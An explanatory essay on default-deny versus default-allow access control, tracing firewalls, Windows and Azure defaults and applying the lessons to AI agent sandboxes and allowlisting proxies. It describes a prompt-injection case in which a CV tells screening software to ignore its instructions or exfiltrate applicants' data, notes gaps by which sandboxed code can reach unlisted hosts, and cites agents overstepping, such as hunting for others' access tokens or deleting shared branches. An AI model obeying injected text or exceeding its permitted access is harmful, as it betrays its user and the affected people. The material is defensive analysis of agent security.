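# Default-deny and default-allow: what firewalls, mobile permissions, browsers and cloud access rules predict for AI agents

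## What default-deny means, and what an AI agent can reach

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides which requests to allow, such as a connection to a server, a program's attempt to read a file, or an employee's attempt to open a database. It follows rules written in advance, but no set of rules covers every request. Under default-deny, the system refuses any request that no rule mentions, so the rules amount to an allowlist, a list of what may happen. Under default-allow, the system permits such a request, so the rules amount to a denylist, a list of what may not happen. Older writing calls these lists whitelists and blacklists, and often calls default-allow "default permit".

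Designers of network firewalls, phones, browsers and cloud platforms have had to choose between default-deny and default-allow, and over several decades all four moved some way towards default-deny. The makers of AI agents now face the same choice. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using other software. It can read a person's files, run commands on their computer and contact websites on their behalf.

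### One request under each default

A firewall stands between an organisation's network and the internet. The *Firewalls* chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 computer security textbook describes a common design in which the firewall compares each connection with a list of rules, from the top down, and applies the first rule that matches. A short list might have one rule that lets anyone reach the mail server and a last rule that drops everything else. The last rule is the default, and here it makes the firewall default-deny. If an administrator changes it to "allow everything" and adds rules above it to block services known to be dangerous, the firewall becomes default-allow.

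Suppose a department sets up a file server and forgets to tell the administrator, so neither version of the list has a rule for it. Under default-allow, the firewall lets outside connections through. Partners outside the organisation can get their files, but so can an attacker if the server has a flaw, and nothing in the daily running of the network draws attention to the missing rule. Under default-deny, the firewall drops connections from both the attacker and the partners. The partners complain, and the administrator then checks the server's configuration and, if it seems safe, adds a rule to allow connections.

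The classic argument for default-deny rests on this difference in how mistakes come to light. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles, telling designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will not think properly about every object, so denying access by default is safer. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to allow access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". They did not argue that people who write allowlists make fewer mistakes.

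The same paper also lists least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. Default-deny determines what happens to requests the rules don't cover, while least privilege concerns how much the rules allow, and a system can easily have one without the other. For example, an administrator who answers the file-server complaint by opening the whole department's network to the internet still runs default-deny, but without least privilege.

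### Two errors, and who pays for them

Any rule can go wrong by permitting a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one, an error known here as a false denial. The Berkeley chapter's case for default-deny is that a security failure often costs far more than a lost function. A little arithmetic makes the reasoning explicit. Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through, and *D* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusal is the cheaper default when

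*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If *H* is a thousand times *D*, refusal wins once more than about one unlisted request in a thousand is harmful.

Different people usually bear the harm from a false denial and the harm from a wrongly permitted request, although the calculation treats them as one person. A false denial immediately harms the person whose work stops and, to a lesser extent, the administrator who fields the complaint. A wrongly permitted request harms the organisation, or the customers whose data it holds, perhaps months later and perhaps never, and the CS 161 textbook points out that attackers are unlikely to announce themselves.

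Saltzer and Schroeder considered it an advantage that refusals are noticed quickly, because someone would then correct the rule. But this also means that nearly all the complaints an administrator hears are about strictness. The quickest way to end them is to grant people more access than they need, so that their next request also succeeds. This over-granting leaves the system formally default-deny while the allowlist grows to include access nobody uses. Saltzer and Schroeder had some sense of this danger. Another of their eight principles, "psychological acceptability", is that the interface should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply the protection correctly.

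### Ranum's claim and Miessler's reply

The best-known polemic for default-deny came thirty years later, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) by Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls. Ranum put "default permit" first on his list. His main example was the early network manager who blocked a few incoming services, such as remote login and file transfer, and let everything else through. Each time someone found a flaw in a service that was still open, the manager had to decide whether to block it before an attacker arrived. Ranum saw this race as the symptom of a bad default. He found the same fault in ordinary computers, which run any program the user clicks on unless antivirus software recognises it as bad.

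The second item on Ranum's list was "enumerating badness", the habit of keeping a catalogue of known threats. Antivirus packages then recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry estimates he cited put the number of new threats at 200 to 700 a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, and he thought it absurd to track 75,000 viruses when anyone could track 30 programs. He had also protected a bank's website by listing what was legitimate. He persuaded his client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

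The comparison is uneven because it sets all the malware in the world against the programs of one expert user. Kurt Wismer, a reader commenting on a later essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, objected to this way of counting and said that new legitimate programs far outnumber new malicious ones worldwide. An allowlist is short when it serves one person or one fixed purpose, as the bank's did, but it need not be short for a whole company. Ranum reported that executives told him this, and he answered that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing.

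Ranum wrote that default-deny "takes dedication, thought, and understanding" and that this is why people so seldom do it, yet in the next sentence he wrote that it is "not that much harder to do" than default permit.

Daniel Miessler, another security practitioner, replied that the idea was great but that most administrators could not use it. They look after systems that other people wrote and "barely have the power to ask for patches to be installed", let alone to rebuild security on a new basis. He thought Ranum's ideas belonged in the design of future products and programming languages. The two agreed about which default is safer, but differed over whether the people who would have to write the list know enough to do so and have the authority to enforce it on a system already in use.

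Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, took Ranum's side in a magazine column that November but explicitly stated the same condition, that default-deny works in practice only with "a solid handle on what people actually need to do". His example of it working was bank tellers, who are allowed to carry out only a small set of transactions. The example is a good one partly because a teller's work changes so little. Schneier made a similar distinction in *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011). He wrote that allowlists suit an office door, where few people should enter, and denylists suit a casino, which admits nearly everyone. He thought general-purpose computers had ended up with denylists because their uses were too varied for a fixed set of programs. He also asked who controls the list, which Ranum had not addressed. Apple's approval of iPhone apps was an allowlist, and Schneier thought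 Apple ran it mainly to control a market.

Experience with firewalls, phone permissions, browser sandboxes and cloud access rules can show whether default-deny is "not that much harder". Different people have to write the list in each case, and the results differ.

### What to do when the list is silent

A system can refuse an unlisted request and leave the person affected to ask for a new rule. This keeps the decision with whoever maintains the list, and it is tolerable when unlisted requests are rare.

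It can also stop and ask a person through an approval prompt. The user knows what they were trying to do but may know little about the risk. Agent products commonly offer this as one setting among several. In the Claude apps, a user can choose for each action whether to always allow it, require approval or block it, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

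Software can judge the request instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users tired of the prompts and stopped reading them closely, so Anthropic built a separate model that reviews proposed actions and decides whether to block them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported that this automatic review would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August.

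When a prompt or a reviewer handles unlisted requests, each request still waits for a decision before it runs, so the system is formally default-deny. How much protection this gives depends on how often requests are approved, and on whether the person or model deciding can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The working parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by its loop, in which a model acts for a user by repeatedly calling tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user types an instruction. Ordinary software combines it with other text, including a description of the available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command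 to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, and a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness as the runtime infrastructure "that mediates between model output and external action". The harness is a natural place for a rule because it can block a call whatever the model has written. But the rule applies only to the command as written. Once the command starts a program, that program can open files and connections itself, and only limits in the operating system (a sandbox) or on the network will stop it.

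An agent's tools determine what it can do. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model can read photographs of the receipts and work out the amounts, but it cannot submit them without a tool for the company's expense system. Some tools come with the harness, typically a shell for running commands, a file editor and a web fetcher. Others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The harness's protections may not cover these tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change the tools it offers during a conversation, so a list that someone has already checked may become out of date.

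Many tools need credentials, such as a password, an access token or a logged-in browser session. When an agent files expenses with an employee's access token, the expense system treats the agent's request as the employee's own. If the token also opens the payroll records, the agent can reach those too, whether or not the task requires them.

The last part is outbound access, the ability to open connections to other computers. An agent needs it to read documentation or install software, but the same connection can carry data out, since even the address in a web page request can contain private text. Some operators send all of an agent's traffic through an allowlisting proxy, a relay that blocks connections to any host not on its list. Ranum's count of 30 programs has no obvious equivalent for web addresses, and Christodorescu and colleagues state that nobody can practically list every safe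 one.

They also show how narrow least privilege would be for an agent. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a project-tracking site that the work is done, the agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. It needs no access to the rest of the site or the user's browser. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. A phone app's developer can declare its permissions before anyone installs it, but no one knows which privileges an agent needs until the user types the request.

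### Attack, error and overreach

An agent reads material written by strangers, who may include instructions meant to turn it away from its user's task. This is called prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives a mild example in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A human recruiter who found the line would treat it as information about the applicant, but a model may obey it because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), warned that current defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

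Now suppose the hidden line is an instruction to email the other applicants' details to an outside address. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. A default-deny rule on outgoing mail would block the email even though the model had already been fooled. The same rule would not stop the original trick, because approving candidates is the job the recruiter gave the agent.

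An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Besides prompt injection, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, and overeager behaviour, in which it pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved. For example, an agent that assumes a shared resource is a disposable test copy has made an honest mistake, while one that responds to a login error by searching the computer for other people's access tokens is overeager. The company also lists a misaligned model, one pursuing a goal of its own, as a possible cause, but wrote at the time that it was not seeing this in practice.

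Default-deny blocks any action that isn't on the allowlist, whatever led the agent to try it, but agents often overreach through actions that are on the list. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent started to delete the copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Programmers use the same version-control program to save work and to delete it, so an allowlist that names only the program permits both.

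## Network firewalls: inbound traffic was denied, outbound traffic mostly was not

Firewall rules are coarse in the same way. A rule that lets a partner company connect to a file server usually cannot allow the partner to fetch files while blocking it from deleting them. Firewalls have been in use since about 1987, and refusing unlisted connections from outside became normal, first at the edge of organisations' networks and later on home PCs. Connections started from inside mostly remained allowed, and an intruder or a misdirected agent would use these to send data out.

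### How a packet filter reads its rules

Computers send data across a network in small pieces called packets. Each packet has a header with its source address, its destination address and a port number, which by convention shows the service it is for (25 for email, 80 for the web). A packet filter allows or blocks each packet based only on its header. Ingham and Forrest's *Network Firewalls* traces the use of packet filters for security to a 1989 paper by Jeff Mogul. The filter checks each packet against a list of rules like this one, in order, and applies the first rule that matches.

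| Rule | From | To | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner company | Payroll server | Any | Deny |
| 2 | Partner company | Internal network | Any | Allow |
| 3 | Anyone | Web server | Web | Allow |
| 4 | Anyone | Anywhere | Any | Deny |

If a stranger tries to log in to the payroll server, the connection matches none of the first three rules, so the fourth rule drops it. A connection from the partner company matches rule 1 if it is to the payroll server and rule 2 if it is to anything else inside the network.

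Now suppose the administrator thought of the payroll server late and put its rule second, below the one that lets the partner in. The filter stops at the first match, so it never reaches the payroll rule and lets the partner through. The list still has the same four rules and ends in "deny all". Nobody complains, because the mistake doesn't stop anyone's work.

Microsoft later removed this problem in Windows Vista. Johansson explained in *Managing the Windows Vista Firewall* that a block rule overrides an allow rule regardless of their order, and that the default applies only if neither matches.

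### Connection tracking and proxies

When someone in the office opens a web page, the page arrives as inbound traffic, and rule 4 treats it like any other unlisted packet. The first packet filters did not record which side had started a connection, so administrators left open all the ports numbered 1024 and above, where replies arrive. Darmohray's *firewalls and fairy tales* describes a university administrator who blocked incoming Telnet, an old remote-login service. The students published their own table of port numbers, which assigned Telnet to the last four digits of people's telephone extensions. Most of these numbers were above 1024, so the firewall let the traffic through.

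A stateful firewall closes this hole by keeping a table of open connections. It adds an entry when a computer inside the network starts a connection, lets in the replies that belong to it, and removes the entry when the connection ends. The high ports can then stay closed to all other inbound traffic. Default-deny for inbound traffic therefore caused users little disruption, because they could still browse while the firewall refused every connection started from outside. The design also rests on the assumption that any connection started from inside is wanted.

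A few services needed inbound connections. In one mode of FTP, the old file transfer protocol, the server opens a second connection back to the user, and the chat program ICQ did much the same. Firewalls needed special handling or a proxy for these services.

A proxy is a program on the firewall that receives the user's connection, reads the traffic, and opens a separate connection to the other side. Ranum (1992), in *A Network Firewall*, described the proxies at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker with more than 30,000 machines on its internal network. The FTP proxy understood individual commands, so it could let staff download any file from the Internet but block the command for uploading one. Another proxy, then under review, slowed outgoing Telnet data to 1,200 baud. A person typing would not notice the limit, but it would discourage anyone from copying a large file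 out through a terminal window.

Proxy firewalls needed a new program for every protocol. Darmohray recalls that new protocols multiplied in the late 1990s and that proxy vendors spent those years catching up. Some proxies also made users log in to the firewall before connecting onwards, while others needed extra software on each PC. Packet filters stayed popular because they required nothing extra from users and because most administrators could not write proxies.

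### From an open network to a firewall on every PC

The early Internet's users were a small community that valued openness, and administrators routinely gave guest accounts to people from other sites. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, badly disrupted the network. Darmohray dates the end of "blind trust" to that event, though Ingham and Forrest think the Internet's growth would soon have ended it anyway. After the worm, administrators began using the routers they already owned to filter traffic. This made them unpopular, and Darmohray suggests that anyone who gave a talk on network security in those years could expect a hostile audience.

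DEC's gateways became a product almost by accident. As Ranum and Avolio tell it, Ranum was running an Internet gateway for a DEC sales support unit and did not want to give colleagues accounts on it. He wrote the first FTP proxy over a Christmas break. A salesman then sold "a firewall like" it to a very large customer, and Ranum had to copy the system and write a manual. DEC shipped the result, called SEAL, in 1992. Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* calls it the first commercial firewall, though Nir Zuk, who helped build a rival product at Check Point, says in the same article that Check Point's was the first that worked.

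Ranum's argument against giving users accounts on the gateway is an early version of his later argument for default-deny. If users have accounts, the manager has to guess every bad thing they might do and rush to prevent it. If they use proxies instead, the rule becomes "that which is not explicitly permitted is prohibited".

Home computers had no administrator to write such rules. The first release of Windows XP included a firewall, but Microsoft left it switched off and, according to *Exploring The Windows Firewall* by Microsoft security strategist Steve Riley, buried it behind too many mouse clicks. In August 2003 the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a repair in July, but the worm could infect computers that lacked it without the user doing anything. Because the firewall was off by default, most of the people who needed it were not protected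 by it. Riley says it would have stopped Blaster on any machine where someone had turned it on.

Within days Microsoft had decided to change the setting on new copies of XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). Existing users got the change in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a large free update that turned on a new stateful firewall. Microsoft (2004) said the firewall dropped unsolicited incoming traffic, apart from listed exceptions. The firewall also worked during startup, which mattered because attacks at Blaster's height came as often as every four minutes. Johansson calculated that one machine in twelve would have caught the worm during a restart if its firewall came on late.

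Some programs stopped working properly, and Microsoft published a list of them. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted that the list included several anti-virus and firewall products whose makers had had months to prepare. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a notice on the US cybersecurity agency's website, advised people to back up their computers first. Riley later wrote that many customers had feared their applications would break but that few applications did. The firewall could affect only programs that waited for incoming connections, and most programs on a PC start their own connections.

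### How Southampton changed its default

The Department of Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton had made the same change by hand a few years earlier, as *The Use of Firewalls in an Academic Environment* (Chown, Read and DeRoure, 2000) describes. The department had 1,300 users and over 600 computers. In the summer of 1998 an intruder had broken into the central campus servers, and every department lost its Internet connection for five days while staff rebuilt the servers.

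The department installed its firewall that August and for several months let it forward all traffic. The firewall logged connections, so the staff could see what people used. They also surveyed academics and postgraduates, and were surprised that very few reported running anything obscure.

The staff then wrote a pair of rules for each common service, one for connections to known servers and one for connections to any other machine in the department. A final rule accepted all other traffic. In January 1999 the staff told users that default-deny was coming and began to reject connections that matched the second rule in each pair. They also blocked ports that well-known attack tools used. One postgraduate complained because his own software used port 12345, which the attack tool NetBus also used. He switched to another port.

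An early version of the list had 38 rules, the last of which still accepted any service from anyone to anywhere. The department would refuse every connection that reached that rule once the default changed, so the staff worked to reduce the number of these connections. By June they had reduced it as far as they could, and they announced a date for the change. On 1 September 1999 they changed the action on the last rule from "accept" to "reject".

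Afterwards, there were at most five requests a month for new long-term exceptions. Requests for temporary exceptions, usually for software demonstrations, were more frequent but manageable. The equipment and software had cost nearly £15,000, and upkeep took two or three hours a week. For about a month people blamed the firewall for network faults, most of which it had not caused. In one case the cause was another site's new firewall, which the user at that site had never heard of.

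Two choices help explain the calm. The staff chose to handle requests quickly, because one reply to the questionnaire had said that the policy must let new services open at short notice. They had also agreed to open any service without a known security problem, except seven, mostly for remote login and email, which they kept for centrally managed machines. The department therefore combined default-deny for packets with something close to default-allow for requests, which kept false denials short and still meant that somebody knew about each opening.

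In five weeks of early 2000, the firewall logged about 1.3 million incoming connections and rejected 174,510 (13%). About 42% of the rejections were web requests, mostly from search-engine crawlers and others looking for web servers that the department no longer ran, and 22% were email, most of it apparently spam. Chown and colleagues were "very confident" that the vast majority of the rejected connections were unwanted. They were probably right, but the log did not record what outsiders were trying to do, and people whose connections fail seldom know whom to ask.

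The case shows that a default can change without a revolt, even among people used to academic freedom. But the change had unusual help from a research grant, a recent disaster, and technical staff who could spend a year on it. Chown and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in ten sites on the UK's academic network had a default-deny policy in either direction. Southampton's own policy covered only inbound traffic.

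### Traffic that moved to the open ports

The sender chooses the port number, as the students with the telephone extension had worked out. Nearly every organisation leaves the web's ports open to outgoing traffic, so anyone whose program is blocked elsewhere has a reason to disguise its traffic as web browsing. Southampton's staff knew that players of the computer game Quake could reach game servers by wrapping their traffic in HTTP, the web's protocol. Encrypted remote login posed the same problem, because users can send other services' traffic through it.

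Mainstream products did this too. Riley explains that Microsoft's Messenger used port 1863 and switched to port 80 if a firewall blocked it. An administrator could try to block the login servers instead, but Microsoft had many of them and kept changing the list. Riley thought a rule to block Messenger would be too complicated to maintain.

The Internet's technical standards are published in a series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. RFC 3093, an April Fools' joke from 2001, proposed a "Firewall Enhancement Protocol" that would carry all other Internet traffic inside HTTP, so that organisations could keep their firewalls while users bypassed them. RFC 3205, a serious document from the following year, advised designers who built new services on HTTP not to use the web's standard port by default.

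The firewall still enforced its rules and blocked every port not on its list, but the listed port came to carry much of the traffic that the list had kept out. To control such traffic, a filter has to check which computer is at the other end or what the connection contains, which is why the proxies now placed around AI agents list host names.

### What real rule sets permitted

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, but Avishai Wool, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, studied them twice. In a study published in 2004, he checked 37 rule sets, collected from Check Point firewalls in 2001, for twelve kinds of error. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), he checked 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 kinds of error. Of the 84, 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls.

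He found that 42% of the firewalls let Windows file-sharing and related services in from outside, although worms were known to spread that way. More than 45% let email, file transfer or name lookups reach over 256 internal addresses, although hardly any network has that many servers for one purpose. Outbound rules seemed to be worse. Over 80% allowed more than 256 machines to send email directly to the Internet, and over 60% allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing. Over 60% also had a rule that let some group of machines reach any destination using any service. Such a rule lets traffic through before the "deny all" at the bottom of the list can block it.

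These firewalls belonged to organisations that had bought software to audit their rules, in some cases because they felt the rules had got out of hand, so they were not a random sample. Wool also judged them by general good practice without knowing what each company had intended, and he grants that the email setting may suit a small business. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to firewalls in general, but they show what professional administrators left in place at dozens of companies.

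Longer lists had more errors. Wool scored each Check Point firewall by multiplying its rules by its network interfaces and adding the number of computers and groups that the rules refer to. Across both brands, with a comparable score for Cisco's, he found that

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10.

A Check Point firewall with the median figures from Wool's sample (79 rules, four interfaces and 572 objects) has a complexity score of 888 and should have 13 or 14 of the 36 errors he checked for. A firewall ten times as complex should have eight more. Part of this increase may occur simply because a longer list of rules has more chances to fail each test. Wool advised replacing one big firewall with several small ones. Ranum's case for default-deny had relied on short lists, such as the 30 programs on his own computer, but a company's list grows over time.

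Firewalls running later software versions had slightly fewer errors in the first study, but the version made no difference in the second. Wool's explanation is that eight of the twelve errors in the first study depended on global settings, and Check Point had shipped better defaults for those. The second study counted only errors in rules that administrators wrote themselves, which newer software did not reduce.

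### Why outbound traffic stayed open

DEC's gateways were mainly meant to prevent "an unauthorized or unnoticed leak of data to the outside", and they did not restrict incoming data at all. DEC had trade secrets to protect and people who could write proxies, but most buyers wanted a firewall to keep attackers out. For the same reason, 21 of Wool's 36 errors concern inbound traffic.

Outbound default-deny is also harder to maintain. Connection tracking lets a firewall refuse unsolicited inbound traffic without affecting nearly all ordinary programs, but a program that fetches its own updates or checks its licence starts an outbound connection, so somebody has to add it to the allowlist. Southampton blocked outbound traffic in only a few cases, such as an attack tool and some shared PCs that staff wanted to reserve for scanning and writing CDs. The university also blocked Napster, a music-sharing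 service that made up 10% of its off-campus traffic, but Chown and colleagues pointed out that students could switch to Gnutella.

Microsoft rebuilt the firewall for Windows Vista so that it could filter outbound traffic, but left outbound connections allowed by default. The original plan was to ship it with filtering turned on in both directions, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Windows Vista Firewall*. A Microsoft representative said that large organisations and government departments wanted their own administrators to manage the feature, as ZDNet Australia's *Microsoft takes down barrier in Vista firewall* reported. Greg Sullivan, a Vista product manager quoted by IT World Canada, said that the calls to support staff at Microsoft and the PC makers would be "a very high cost to pay for very little benefit". Microsoft sold outbound filtering as part of OneCare, a subscription at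 $49.95 a year.

Riley and Johansson argued that filtering outbound traffic had little benefit. If malware gets onto a PC whose user has administrator rights, it can turn the firewall off. If it lacks those rights, the firewall prompts the user to allow or block a connection, described by ports and addresses that mean nothing to them, and the user clicks yes to dismiss the prompt. More often the malware uses a program that already has permission, so no prompt appears. Riley called outbound filtering "security theater". In Microsoft's *Vista Firewall hobbled?*, an employee described a relative who used ZoneAlarm, a rival firewall that prompted her about each program. The prompts annoyed and confused her so much that she asked him to remove it.

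Johansson conceded that outbound filtering would have stopped some past worms, but he expected worm authors to adapt once enough people used it. He also described a limit that Vista did turn on for outbound connections from Windows background services. Each service has its own identity, so the firewall can restrict it to the connections it needs, and a hijacked service cannot use another service's permissions. Microsoft could write the list of allowed connections itself because it knew what its own services needed.

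Most of this argument concerns a filter that runs on the infected computer and a list that an ordinary user has to write. Malware on a PC cannot switch off a separate firewall, and that firewall does not prompt the user. Malware can still send traffic through an approved program if the rules name only programs or ports, but not if they also name the few destinations the machine needs. Riley himself thought outbound rules were useful when administrators wanted to forbid particular kinds of traffic. The case against outbound filtering is strong for a home PC, which might need to contact anything, and much weaker for a server with one job.

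### The SolarWinds servers

Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, usually runs on its own server. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a backdoor in it. The backdoor potentially exposed nearly 18,000 organisations, and the attackers stole email and other data from a much smaller number, including US government agencies. To receive instructions, the backdoor first had to make an outbound connection to a server the attackers controlled.

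Senator Ron Wyden asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks, whether firewalls could have stopped the SolarWinds attack. SolarWinds' chief executive had told his office that Orion servers did not need to contact unknown computers on the Internet. CISA (2021) agreed in its reply of 3 June that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". CISA had seen victims whose firewalls were configured this way and blocked the backdoor's attempts to connect, and the attackers got no further.

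The government's monitoring system, EINSTEIN, had missed the traffic. It looked for known signs of attack, and CISA explained that nobody had yet identified any for this one. Ranum had criticised lists of known threats for this weakness. A firewall that refused all unlisted destinations could have blocked the traffic without recognising the attackers' server as hostile.

CISA cautioned that blocking outbound connections does not work against every kind of intrusion, and that some agencies may be unable to do it because of how they operate. Security experts told SC Magazine that the measure alone would not have kept intruders out. The letter does not include a count of the victims saved by this measure.

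Official advice had always favoured the stricter default. The US standards institute, NIST, recommends that firewalls block all inbound and outbound traffic except what an organisation wants, and the National Security Agency gives similar advice. CISA told Wyden that it agreed with both, but that ordering agencies to adopt particular settings on a broad scale would be impractical because their needs differ. Miessler had made a similar point in his reply to Ranum.

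### Azure stops handing out Internet access

Companies now run many of their servers as virtual machines, which are computers rented in a cloud provider's data centre. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used to connect a new virtual machine to the Internet even if the customer hadn't configured a connection. Azure assigned the machine a hidden public address, and the machine could contact any computer on the Internet.

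Microsoft planned to end default outbound access in Azure and postponed the date to March 2026, according to *How to identify Azure resources using default outbound Internet access?* (hspinto, 2025). The new default has applied in Azure's web portal since 1 April 2026, according to *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks* (aimeelittleton, 2026), a post on the company's networking blog. New virtual networks are now private, so a machine on one has no public outbound access until the customer sets it up. *Networking Foundation* (Helm, 2026) still described the change this way in August.

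Microsoft left the open default in place on all its customers' existing networks, including for machines added to them later, which avoided breaking anything already running. Customers can also turn off the private setting for a new network. Tools that request an older version of Azure's programming interface still get the open default, and as of late April the change had not reached Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud systems automatically.

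Microsoft's *Default outbound access in Azure* warns that Windows cannot activate or download updates on a new private network until the customer adds an outbound connection. The page gives security as one reason for the change. Another is that the hidden addresses belonged to Microsoft and could change without notice, which might disrupt customers who depended on them.

Microsoft has thus reversed, for cloud servers, the choice it made for Vista. This time the change mostly affects administrators, who can be expected to know what their servers connect to, but it requires little of that knowledge. Microsoft recommends that customers attach a NAT gateway, a shared exit through which all the machines on a network can reach the Internet. The gateway blocks inbound connections but does not require a list of permitted destinations. Unless the customer writes separate rules for outbound traffic,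 a compromised server behind the gateway can contact an attacker as easily as before.

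## Allowlists for agents' outbound access

Several makers of programming agents are stricter than Azure and block an agent's outbound connections unless the destination is on a list. Such a list would have been short for the Orion servers, but an agent's list has to cover whatever its user asks for next. By default, OpenAI's agent has no network access, while GitHub's can reach a long list of common hosts.

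### One connection through the proxy

Suppose a user has turned on Claude Code's shell sandbox, and the agent runs a command that installs a Python package. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the harness starts the command inside the sandbox, where it can reach the network only through an allowlisting proxy. On Linux, the command runs on a private network whose only way out is a relay to the proxy. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox on the same computer, and programs find it through environment variables, settings that a program can read when it starts.

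The installer requests a connection to pypi.org, the main registry of Python packages, through the proxy. The proxy looks for the name in its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its IP address and checks that the address does not point to the user's own machine. It then opens the connection and relays traffic in both directions. If the name is on neither list, the command waits while the user or a reviewing model decides. Under a stricter setting, the proxy refuses the connection at once. Claude Code adds the refused host's name to the command's output, so the model can identify what went wrong.

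Any program the command starts also runs inside the sandbox, so a script hidden in the package has no more network access than the command that installed it.

Programs that ignore the proxy environment variables cannot connect, even to an allowed host. These include most database drivers and ssh, the standard remote-login program. The user sees a network error and may try to fix the allowlist, which isn't the cause. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user's tests could not reach an outside service, and someone replied that the JavaScript program making the requests had to use the proxy variable. Early firewalls had similar trouble with FTP and ICQ.

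### What the proxy can read

A basic proxy can read the host name and port number, because the program has to supply them to get a connection. HTTPS encrypts everything else, so the proxy cannot read the path (which identifies a page or project on the host), the method (usually GET for fetching something and POST for submitting something) or the contents. Anthropic warns that because its proxy relies on the name the program supplies, code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

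To see more, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, read it and encrypt it again before sending it on. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, does this by default. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* says that each rule names a host, a port and the programs that may use them, and that a user can add limits on methods and paths.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows how a proxy can restrict what a program does on a host as well as which hosts it can reach. In a new sandbox with no rules, the user tries to fetch a line of text from GitHub's API. The proxy refuses and logs the host, port, program and reason. The user then adds a rule that gives this program read-only access to the host, and the same request succeeds. When the user tries to open an issue in a GitHub project, the proxy refuses because the request uses POST, which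 the read-only rule doesn't allow. A proxy that could check only host names would have had to allow both the fetch and the new issue or block both.

OpenShell blocks any host that no rule mentions. Users can also write rules about methods and paths, but by default OpenShell only logs requests that break these rules and still sends them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to learn what an agent needs, then switching to enforcement. A user who forgets to switch has default-deny for hosts but default-allow for what the agent does on the hosts it can reach.

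### Current defaults and their gaps

The table gives the defaults from the makers' 2026 documentation, including OpenAI's *Agent internet access* for Codex in the cloud and *Agent approvals & security* for Codex on a user's machine.

| Product | Outbound access by default | Main gaps in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Full access for setup scripts, then none for the agent | Setup scripts |
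| Codex on a user's machine | None for commands; Codex asks before running one that needs the network | Web search, MCP servers, app connectors, browser use |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | Firewall on, with GitHub's recommended allowlist | MCP servers, setup steps |
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Sandbox off; once on, the allowlist starts empty | Web tools, MCP servers, excluded commands |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Preset allowlist | MCP connectors, GitHub traffic, hosts with stored keys |
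| NVIDIA OpenShell | Refused unless a rule matches host, port and program | OpenShell's own connection to a model |

Codex cloud runs a setup script that downloads what the project needs, then turns off the network before the agent starts. OpenAI also removes the environment's secrets, such as access tokens, before the agent starts. When the agent reads text written by strangers, it therefore has fewer secrets to reveal and no connection to send them over. The setup phase is default-allow, so a malicious package could still do harm during it.

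On a user's own machine, Codex has one setting that turns on the network for commands and another that turns on the proxy. Both are off by default. A user who turns on only the network, perhaps to fix one failed download, lets commands reach every host instead of none.

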